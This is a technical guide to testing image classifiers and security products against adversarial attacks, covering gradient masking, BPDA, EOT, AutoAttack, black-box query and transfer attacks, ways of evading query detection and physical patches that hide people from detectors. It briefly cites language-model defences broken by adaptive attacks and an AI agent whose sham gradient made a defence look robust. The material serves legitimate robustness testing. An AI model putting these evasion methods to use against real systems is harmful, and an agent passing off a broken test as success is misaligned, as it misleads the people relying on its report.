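White-box attacks should beat black-box ones because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If a white-box attack does worse, it may be too weak. In the designers' own tests of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, the model was 80% accurate under the white-box attack but only 67% accurate on adversarial images made on a different network. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because two attacks with the same average can succeed on different images.

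A small gap doesn't prove masking, though. On Mądry and colleagues' hardened digit network, Croce and Hein's best gradient attack left 90.6% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 88.6%. Athalye and colleagues believe this kind of training does not mask gradients. The gap does show that the gradient attack could have been stronger.

To check that an attack has enough steps, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number and seeing whether the success rate stays the same. For ε = 8/255 on ordinary photographs, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although some cases have needed a million. But an attack can pass this check without finding the worst case. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off after a few steps, at a lower loss than a better attack reaches.

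A gradient-based attack such as PGD should normally find adversarial examples more reliably than random search. To check this, Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If random noise fools the model on an image where PGD failed, the gradients aren't guiding the attack properly.

The tester can also check the attack code by running it on the model with its defence removed. If the attack can't fool the undefended model, the code is probably broken. If the defence uses randomness, the tester can fix the random choice and attack that one version. The attack should succeed there before anyone tries it on the full defence.

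Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist blindly. They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and they know of strong defences that fail at least one.

### BPDA and EOT

When a check points to masking, the tester needs better gradients. Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) for steps that have no useful gradient. Call the troublesome step g, the model's loss L, and a smooth function that resembles g the stand-in s. The attack runs the real g on the image, finds the gradient of the loss at the result, and then passes that gradient back through s:

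∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ J_s(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(z), at z = g(x)

Here J_s(x) is the table of slopes of s, which shows how each output of the stand-in changes with each input pixel. Many preprocessing steps change an image only slightly, so the simplest stand-in is s(x) = x, which pretends that the step does nothing. The formula then becomes

∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z L(z), at z = g(x)

For the rounding step, this gives the attack the model's own gradient for the pixel at 0.60 instead of zero. If that gradient points towards a darker pixel, PGD moves the pixel to 0.55 and crosses the jump.

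The attack still has to run the real step on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack either failed completely or became many times less effective. Such an attack optimises against a different system from the one in use. Because its gradients are approximate, BPDA also often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

If the step changes the image too much for s(x) = x to work, the tester can train a network to approximate it. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate various image compressors and used it for the backward pass. Under adaptive attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255, a standard classifier with JPEG-compressed inputs was only 0.24% accurate.

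For randomness, the standard tool is EOT (expectation over transformation), which is also how attackers make printed patches work from many angles. If t is a random transformation of the image, EOT attacks the average loss:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

At each step, the attack draws n random transformations, computes a gradient for each, and follows the average. In the example with two settings, the average of +3 and −1 is +1, so the attack correctly brightens the pixel. Every step needs n gradients, so a 100-step attack with ten transformations per step needs 1,000 gradient calculations per image.

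Athalye and colleagues used these tools on nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, including one that randomly resized images, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce their accuracy below the claimed levels.

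### AutoAttack

Many testers lack the time or skill to tune PGD for every model. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, the package behind the RobustBench leaderboard, to need no tuning. It combines four attacks:

- APGD with the usual loss is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. After each cut it resumes from the best image so far.
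- Targeted APGD uses a loss that doesn't depend on the size of the scores, and it tries nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into another label. It also tries nine labels.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's output scores.

The loss in the second attack is a variant of this one, called DLR (difference of logits ratio):

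DLR = −(z_y − max z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss subtracts the correct label's score from the highest score for any other label, then divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 300 and the next two score 100 and 50, the loss is (100 − 300)/(300 − 50) = −0.8. Dividing every score by 100 doesn't change the loss, so an overconfident classifier's large scores can't make the gradient vanish. The loss turns positive when the classifier's answer becomes wrong.

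AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Combining attacks can give a stronger test even when two of them perform about equally well. Against one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 33.6% under targeted APGD and 31.2% under FAB, but 29.4% under the full set because the attacks fooled different images.

The gradient attacks make 19 runs of 100 steps, or 1,900 steps per image, and Square Attack adds 5,000 queries to the model. If a graphics card can process 500 gradient steps or 1,500 queries a second, a test on 1,000 images would take roughly two hours. Ten-step PGD would take only 20 seconds, but two hours is still short for a product test.

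Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those. One digit classifier came with a proof that its accuracy under attack could not fall below 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%. No attack could have reduced it much further, but most models have no such proof.

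AutoAttack still has to be adapted for some defences, such as randomised models. For these, Croce and Hein averaged the gradients over 20 draws, changed Square Attack to average too, and dropped FAB because its adversarial images lie so close to the boundary between labels that slight randomness makes them fail. With averaged gradients, one model's accuracy fell to 26.3%, compared with a reported 52.8%.

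Another hard case is k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly. The defence's reported accuracy under attack was 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Square Attack alone reduced it to 20.4%, while the best gradient attack left it at 32.3% and FAB did not fool the network on any image it had originally classified correctly. By the white-box check above, this is a clear sign of masking, so a tester shouldn't treat 18.5% as final.

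Many security products don't fit AutoAttack because its DLR loss needs at least three scores, and the targeted version needs four. A phishing detector that chooses between "phishing" and "safe" has only two, and a face matcher has one similarity score. A tester can keep AutoAttack's self-adjusting steps, gradient-free attack and worst-case result for each image, but has to write a loss that suits the product.

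### Designing an attack for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed around the details of the defence it has to beat. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied 13 defences from major conferences and broke all of them with existing techniques. Almost all of these defences had already been tested against adaptive attacks in the original papers. One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

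They begin by reading the defence's paper and code and listing reasons it might fail. They then write a loss, choose a way to optimise it, look at what goes wrong and try again. They keep the attack as close to plain PGD as possible, because a simple attack is easier to fix when it fails. If the defence has many parts, they look for the one or two that actually provide the protection and attack those.

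Choosing the loss takes the most care. Suppose a face-verification product has a second model that rejects suspicious uploads. Let a be how far the similarity score is above the acceptance threshold, and b how far the suspicion score is below the rejection threshold. An impostor gets in only if both are positive. If a tester maximises a + b, even a perfect optimiser could choose the wrong image. An upload with a = 0.30 and b = −0.10 scores 0.20 and gets rejected, while one with a = 0.05 and b = 0.05 scores 0.10 and gets in. Maximising the smaller of a and b avoids this. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent when higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found several evaluations that failed because their loss was not consistent.

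An attacker can also evade such a detector by picking a genuine image from another class and altering the attack image until the network's internal features for the two images match, which leaves little difference to detect.

Weak attacks also do damage when developers train models on them. The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy against its designers' attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust.

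Defences for language models have since had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports attack success rates above 90% against most of 12 recent defences, the majority of which had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reasonably concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. AI agents have since weakened that conclusion.

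### AI agents as testers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents, meaning language models that can read files and write and run code, can break published image defences on their own. The benchmark has 51 real implementations from research papers and 24 tidy versions from a course for people learning to attack defences. The agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

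The agent works in four steps: get the defence running, make it produce gradients, try FGSM, then extend FGSM to PGD. In the first round of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the 51 real defences. It completed the first step for 31 of them, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11, so most of its failures came before it had launched any attack. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

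One failure is especially worrying for anyone who plans to rely on an agent's report. When a step had no gradient, the agent wrote a replacement gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. An attack that uses a meaningless gradient fails, which makes the defence look robust.

Results improved within months. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course defences and 30% of the real ones. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. A perfect score may not be possible, because some defences work. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so even AutoAttack would not count as breaking it.

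Those models are well over a year old, and agents have become much better at working with unfamiliar code, so 37% is probably far below what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attack algorithms for language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave agents the more structured job of auditing models that predict breast cancer or death in intensive care from tables of patient data. Each audit covered FGSM, the accuracy of the model's probabilities, the distance to its decision boundary, and whether an attacker could tell which patients were in the training data. The agents received pseudocode for every part and had to turn it into working code within 40 commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each got full marks on all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o got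 full marks on 11 of 18. In one failure, GPT-4o calculated all four parts correctly but then combined them into a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84.

Agents earned full marks by matching the reference answers, so a high score doesn't show that their attack was strong. Some of the medical models use decision trees, which have no gradients, so the instructions told the agents to fit a simple substitute model and attack that instead. The adversarially trained tree models scored a perfect 1.0 for FGSM resistance. Eniolade admits that these models may be robust or the substitute may have pointed the attack in useless directions, and that the test can't be used to distinguish the two. A sensible next check would be to run a gradient-free attack on the tree models themselves, with the same budget. The study also involved no images, so it provides little evidence of how well agents would handle a camera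 or baggage scanner.

### What an adaptive test costs

The fees for running agents are low. In the first *AutoAdvExBench* tests, they ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, and Eniolade's 54 runs cost about $47, or 87 cents each. At those prices, a tester can try several agents on every software update.

Getting the system to run takes much more effort than attacking it. According to the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. For *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers started with 211 suitable papers with public code and got the defences from only 46 of them running. A vendor can save the tester most of this work by supplying a working copy of its model and preprocessing, with gradients where possible.

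If an agent reports a successful attack, the tester can confirm in minutes that the altered images stay within the budget and fool the product. A reported failure takes longer to check, because somebody has to work through the checks for masking and read the attack code. A simple precaution is to also give the agent a deliberately weakened copy of the product. If it can't break that copy, its failure against the real product is no evidence of robustness.

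## How do you test a product whose model you cannot inspect?

Most testers don't get the model's code or weights. A face-verification service might return a similarity score of 0.37, or only the word "rejected". A sealed camera may give only an alarm. PGD can't run directly on these products because it needs gradients. The tester can build the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the product, or send the product many slightly different images and learn from its outputs.

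### Transfer from a surrogate model

The tester can use a surrogate, which is a model that does a similar job to the product's but is open to inspection. The tester downloads or trains one, runs FGSM or PGD on it, saves the altered images as ordinary image files and submits them to the product. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict definition of transfer, in which the attacker sends no queries to the target while making the images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, notes that several studies did not save their images as ordinary files and tested fractional pixel values that such files can't hold.

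*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested transfer attacks on four commercial cloud services. It applied each of 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack to 200 photographs. With surrogates from the common ResNet family, Alibaba's service misclassified an average of 6% of the altered images, Amazon's 7%, Baidu's 19% and Google's 23%. The researchers warn against ranking the services by these figures, which cover only ten kinds of object.

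They also had to decide what counted as a mistake. Amazon's service labelled one baseball photograph "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%), which is a reasonable answer even though the expected label came third. Anyone testing a general-purpose service should decide which labels are acceptable before starting the attack.

FGSM images fooled the services about seven percentage points more often than PGD images did, although PGD is the stronger attack on the surrogate model used to make the images. PGD probably fits its changes too closely to that model.

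Transfer mainly fails because the surrogate is too different from the product's model. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pattern that exploits a convolutional network's reliance on texture, which a transformer may not share. The paper's attack learns from one network of each type. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends at least three surrogates, including one very similar to the target and one very different. Its similarity measure compares the models' internal features, so the vendor can calculate it but an outside tester can't.

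Transfer still works to some extent on recent commercial models. *ADVEDM* (2025) built images on four public models, with ε = 16/255, and tested them on assistants including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Its two attacks succeeded about 20% and 30% less often than when the attacker knew something about the target. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) built images on three public models that match images with text, then sent them to at least 18 other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, through their public interfaces. Its attack beat an earlier one over most of the range tested.

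Some of the evidence for newer transfer methods is weak because the tests were small. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports at least 5% more success than earlier attacks on Baidu's service, from a test on 60 images. If the 5% means percentage points, the difference could be as small as three images. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) used 100 images per attack on three services.

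### Score-based queries

If a product returns a score, a tester can estimate the model's gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the score changes. The four-pixel person detector from earlier had a score of 0.04. If the tester brightens the first pixel by 0.01, the score rises to 0.045, so the slope for that pixel is 0.5. Finding all four slopes takes five queries, one for the original image and one for each changed pixel. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels would need over 150,000 queries for a single gradient, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

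Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced this cost by changing all the pixels at once. Their method adds a random noise pattern u to the image and queries the product, then subtracts the same pattern and queries again. Patterns that make a large difference to the score get a large weight in the average:

gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

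Here P is the score for the label the attacker wants, σ is the size of the noise and n is the number of patterns. With 50 patterns, each estimate takes 100 queries. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how much the attack depends on what the classifier returns. They used targeted attacks at ε = 0.05 on a network with 1,000 labels:

| What the classifier returns | Success rate | Median queries per image |
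|---|---|---|
| A score for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

One commercial service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time. At that price, an attack using full scores would cost about $28 per image, and one using only labels would cost about $6,500.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, searches at random instead of estimating a gradient. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value raised or lowered by ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour inside it to ε above or below the original value, and queries the product. It keeps the change only if the correct label's lead over the next label shrinks. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on.

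On three undefended ImageNet networks at ε = 0.05, successful attacks took an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries. The median for the third network was one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough. But these attacks were untargeted, and the perturbation budget was larger than the usual 8/255. Hardened models are much harder to attack. On Mądry and colleagues' digit network, 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image, left 88.25% accuracy, almost the same as the best white-box result of 88.13%.

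Square Attack also works when gradients are masked. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the same kind of network with an L2 budget of 2.5. Its accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts and 2.4% under one run of Square Attack.

Score-based attacks work poorly when the scores are coarse or noisy. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar random search whose one stated assumption is that scores vary continuously. If a face matcher rounds its similarity score to two decimal places, a change that raises the true score from 0.371 to 0.373 appears to do nothing, so the attack discards it. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the matcher is hard to fool.

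### Decision-based queries

A decision-based attack needs only the product's final answer, such as "match" or "no match". *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced one called the Boundary Attack. Unlike PGD, it starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it gradually towards the original. At each step it tries a small random move sideways and then a small move closer, and it keeps the new image only if the answer is still wrong.

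Attacking a model through its outputs alone can take a lot of queries. On one ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack averaged 1.2 million queries per image before it stopped improving, although it needed far fewer to fool the network with a change that was hard to see.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made better use of the answers that the Boundary Attack discards. Their attack repeats three steps:

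1. Find the boundary between right and wrong answers by repeatedly halving the gap between the original and an image the model gets wrong.
2. Add many small random patterns to the image at the boundary. Count each pattern as +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right, and average them to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong side.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the answer is wrong.

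The table gives the median L2 size of the change on an ImageNet network. A smaller change means a stronger attack.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

For an image of this size, an L2 change of 9.75 typically alters each pixel value by about 6/255, and a change of 0.84 alters it by about 0.6/255. A targeted attack with 20,000 queries still did slightly worse than an untargeted one with 1,000.

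Later methods need fewer queries. In tests in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), RayS, which flips the direction of the change in whole rectangles of pixels, needed 328 queries to reach a median change of 8/255, while HopSkipJump needed 3,591. RayS remains a standard benchmark, and *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses it alongside two other label-only attacks. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries to save queries by searching a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels.

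With a sealed camera, each query is a scene placed in front of the lens. If the alarm needs ten seconds to respond, 5,000 queries for one image take about 14 hours. Sensor noise can also change the answer even when the scene stays the same, so the tester may have to repeat each query and take a majority vote.

Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two commercial services, which recognised brands and celebrities. Fooling these services required much larger changes to most images than fooling laboratory networks did, and the noise was slightly noticeable in some images. One possible reason is that the services apply hidden processing to images before they reach the model.

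### What a hidden preprocessor does

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) put a single preprocessing step in front of an ImageNet classifier. They then ran four decision-based attacks that did not account for that step, usually with 5,000 queries on each of 1,000 images. Preprocessing made the average change needed to fool the classifier, measured by L2 size, up to seven times as large. In the main results for HopSkipJump, one of the four attacks, it rose from 3.6 without preprocessing to 25.5 when the system first shrank a 1,024-pixel-wide image to 224 pixels by bilinear resizing, which averages neighbouring pixels.

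Preprocessing can turn many different inputs into the same image, a property called invariance, and the model then produces the same output for all of them. If a system crops the edge of a picture, a tester learns nothing about the model from a query that changes only the edge. If it rounds pixel values, small changes often disappear.

Nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest kind, can waste most of an attacker's effort. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels on each side keeps about one pixel in 21. An attacker who doesn't know this spreads the change over all the pixels, which should make its L2 size √21, or about 4.6, times larger. Sitawarin and colleagues measured an increase from 3.6 to 16.5, also a factor of about 4.6.

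Part of the headline figure also comes from the way L2 depends on image size. Averaged over every pixel value, an L2 change of 3.6 on the small image and one of 16.5 on the large image are both about 2.4/255. The bilinear result of 25.5 is about 3.7/255, which is only about one and a half times as much. With a per-pixel budget, not knowing about the resizing might matter much less. But image size can't explain the results for JPEG compression, which leaves the dimensions unchanged.

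### Identifying the preprocessor

Sitawarin and colleagues found that an attacker can identify many common preprocessors by guessing and checking.

They start with two images that the product labels differently. By repeatedly mixing the two and checking the label, they find, in about 40 queries, a pair that differ by only 1/255 in one pixel value but still get different labels. Almost any change to the pair that reaches the model is likely to make both images get the same label.

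Next, they guess a preprocessor and make changes to both images that it would remove. If the guess is "crops 16 pixels from each edge", for example, they change only those edge pixels. If the guess is right, the model receives the same two images as before, so the labels stay the same. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change. They repeat the check with new changes until a wrong guess would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

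They tested this on models hosted on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, choosing ten at random for each experiment. Identifying a centre crop took an average of 52 queries, and identifying the JPEG quality took 70. Identifying an arbitrary resizing step took 632, but only 49 when they limited the guesses to common sizes and methods.

The approach can only find preprocessors on the attacker's list, and it requires the product to return the same result whenever it receives the same file. It suits upload services much better than cameras, because an attacker can't change a single pixel by 1/255 through a lens.

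### Attacks that allow for the preprocessor

For cropping and resizing, the researchers avoid the preprocessor altogether. They send images that are already the size the model expects, so the preprocessor leaves them unchanged, and run a normal attack. They then convert the result back to the original size. After a crop, this only means putting the old edges back. For resizing, they calculate the smallest change to the large image that produces the attack image when shrunk. (Image-scaling attacks use a similar calculation to hide one picture inside another.)

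Rounding and JPEG compression need another method. The attack passes each random pattern through a copy of the preprocessor before sending it, so that queries test changes that survive preprocessing. It then maps the estimated gradient back to the original pixels, much as BPDA does.

In the table, "unaware" attacks ignore the preprocessor and "aware" attacks account for it. The untargeted attack is HopSkipJump and the targeted one is QEBA, a related method that searches fewer dimensions. All figures are average L2 changes, measured with the best settings the researchers found.

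| Preprocessor | Untargeted, unaware | Untargeted, aware | Targeted, unaware | Targeted, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | n/a | 19.1 | n/a |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| Bilinear resize, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 90.3 | 30.0 |
| Bicubic resize, 1,024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 91.2 | 23.8 |
| Rounding to 256 levels | 5.0 | 3.9 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
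| Rounding to 64 levels | 7.5 | 3.9 | 39.4 | 23.3 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |
| JPEG quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| JPEG quality 80 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
| JPEG quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 21.0 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 | 78.6 | 75.8 |

An attacker who knows about a crop or a nearest-neighbour resize avoids almost all of the penalty from preprocessing. With JPEG at quality 60, an untargeted attack that accounted for the compression needed a smaller change to the image than it did with no preprocessor. A tester who didn't know about the compression would have reported that it made the classifier more robust.

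Aware attacks recovered less against neural compression and chains of steps. Neural compression kept most of its effect, particularly against targeted attacks, although its figures come from slightly larger images and aren't directly comparable with the rest. With resizing, cropping and JPEG compression together, the aware targeted attack reduced the change from 283.1 to 153.7. With rounding to 256 levels in place of JPEG, it reduced the change only from 122.4 to 97.9. The paper's claim that aware attacks do as well as attacks on the bare model therefore holds for some single steps, but not for the chains that real products use.

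A longer test doesn't solve the problem. When Sitawarin and colleagues gave QEBA up to 50,000 queries, its progress levelled off after about 10,000, and the unaware version never matched the aware one. Tuning helps more, but it also helps the aware version. For JPEG quality 60, better settings reduced the unaware untargeted result from 29.2 to 9.2 and the aware result from 22.2 to 1.5.

Suppose a buyer's standard requires that attacks on a classifier need an average L2 change of more than 8. With JPEG compression at quality 60, the system passes at 9.2 when the tester doesn't know about the compression, but fails at 1.5 when the tester does. The product is the same in both tests, so it passes the first only because of the tester's missing information.

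### Rate limits, query detection and updates

Query attacks can take minutes or days, depending on how fast the product accepts images. Chen and colleagues reported that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 5,000 queries take less than three minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours. If an identity check accepts one selfie a minute, 5,000 queries would take three and a half days.

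Services can also look for attacks by comparing each query with earlier ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) studies these defences, which rely on decision-based attacks often sending up to tens of thousands of nearly identical images.

Some queries are riskier for an attacker than others. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the product recognises it as the bad content the attacker is trying to hide. On an ImageNet classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries in existing attacks would have been flagged. RayS needed only 328 queries, but 244 of them were flagged. The researchers recommend reporting both numbers, so that readers can work out the cost for their own product:

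cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)

They also designed a stealthier version of RayS that makes 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries but 2.1 to 3.4 times more harmless ones. Other attacks had to add far more harmless queries to reduce the number flagged. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that some stealthy attacks send millions of harmless queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is also expensive. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender.

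Query detection protects an online service much better than it protects a camera on general sale, because an attacker can buy the same camera, set off hundreds of alarms at home and use only the finished attack at the site. For an online service, it makes sense to test once with detection switched off, to measure the model, and once with it on, to measure the whole service.

A firmware or server update during a test can change the model, the preprocessing or the threshold. An attack may then fail because it was built on answers from the old version. Testers should record the version and resend a fixed set of images at the start and end of each session. For upload services, it would help to add a few of Sitawarin and colleagues' unstable pairs to this set, because their labels are likely to flip after even a small change to the system.

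### What to ask the vendor for

Model access is the most valuable thing a buyer can negotiate for, because it lets the tester run white-box attacks. If the vendor won't release the weights, the tester could work on the vendor's premises or use a private interface that returns gradients.

Testers should next ask the vendor for the preprocessing settings in the order the product applies them, including image sizes, resizing method, crop, rounding and JPEG quality. Vendors may want to keep these secret, but Sitawarin and colleagues needed only tens or hundreds of queries to find common ones. For an upload service, secrecy therefore hardly hinders an attacker, but it can ruin an honest test.

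Buyers should also ask for unrounded scores and the operating threshold, even if the product shows only "accept" or "reject". In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, using full scores instead of labels alone cut the median number of queries by a factor of more than 200. The contract should give written permission to attack the product, a test account without rate limits or automatic suspension, a fixed software version and notice of any update.

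If the vendor refuses all of this, the tester can still run transfer and label-only attacks. If the attacks fail, the test report should give the number of queries and the surrogate models used, and state plainly that the preprocessing was unknown.

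## How are physical patches made and measured?

Someone who wants to walk past a camera undetected usually can't edit its video, so the attack has to be something the camera can see, such as an adversarial patch on a sticker, a board or a T-shirt. A patch is limited by its size, shape and position rather than by a per-pixel budget (ε), so a threat model for patches should state those three limits, preferably in centimetres.

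Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker that fools image classifiers in almost any scene. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker also on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. They argue that a classifier has to give each picture one label, so it learns to pick the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent than any real object. They expected a detector, which labels each object separately, to report a toaster and still detect everything else, so hiding a person from a detector is a different problem.

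### What the attacker minimises

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tackled that problem with a square board about 40 cm wide, held in front of the body. Their target was YOLOv2, a fast detector whose internals they knew. They ran it on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and pasted the current patch onto every person it found. Then they ran the detector again and adjusted the patch's pixels to lower the scores. In simplified form, they looked for the patch p that minimises

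average over x and t of [ highest objectness in A(p, x, t) ] + a · printability(p) + b · smoothness(p)

Here x is a photograph, t is a random transformation, and A pastes the transformed patch into the photograph. The researchers set the weights a and b by trial and error.

Minimising the first term lowers the detector's score for the person. Averaging that term over random transformations is EOT, applied here to a patch that will be printed. Thys and colleagues varied the patch's rotation, size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. Brown and colleagues also varied its position. Suppose one pattern cuts a person's score to 0.10 when upright but only to 0.70 when tilted. Another cuts it to 0.30 and 0.35. The averages are 0.40 and 0.325, so the optimiser selects the second pattern, which keeps the score below a threshold of 0.4 in both orientations.

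The printability term adds up how far each pixel is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.95 and the nearest printable value is 0.90, it adds 0.05. The smoothness term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

Σ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

A pixel of 0.9 with neighbours of 0.1 and 0.5 adds 0.89 to the penalty, so the penalty is high for fine speckle, which a camera would blur anyway.

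Thys and colleagues tried three versions of the first term and measured how many people YOLOv2 still detected at a threshold of 0.4:

| Patch pasted on each person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Built to lower the "person" class score | 77.58% |
| Built to lower class score × objectness | 39.31% |
| Built to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The 100% figure for the unpatched photographs is true by definition, because the researchers used the detector's own output on them as the correct answer. The best patch therefore had an attack success rate of about 74%, compared with 13% for random noise. All of these figures come from patches added to the photographs digitally. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed copy of the patch and thought it worked quite well if held in the right place, but they didn't count successes.

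### From the file to the camera

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Brown and colleagues left printability out of their objective. Their patch worked in a phone app they hadn't designed it for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest the missing printability term may be one reason, though the app's unknown model could also explain it.

Cloth folds, and the folds change with every step the wearer takes. *UV-Attack* (2025) notes that simple shifts, stretches and rigid 3D models simulate these distortions badly. In *DAP*, Guesmi and colleagues (2024) added artificial creases while optimising their patch. They report success rates of up to 82.28% in digital tests against YOLOv7 and 65% in physical tests against a small version of YOLOv3 running in smart cameras. Because the two tests used different models, the gap between them doesn't show how much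 printing and folding reduced the attack's success rate.

A patch loses fine detail as it gets farther from the camera, because it covers fewer pixels and neighbouring colours blend together. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and its software shrinks each frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide before detection, a 40 cm patch is about 26 pixels wide at 5 m and 6 pixels wide at 20 m. The superpixel patches in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* use larger blocks of colour for this reason. A patch turned 45 degrees to the side also looks about 30% narrower.

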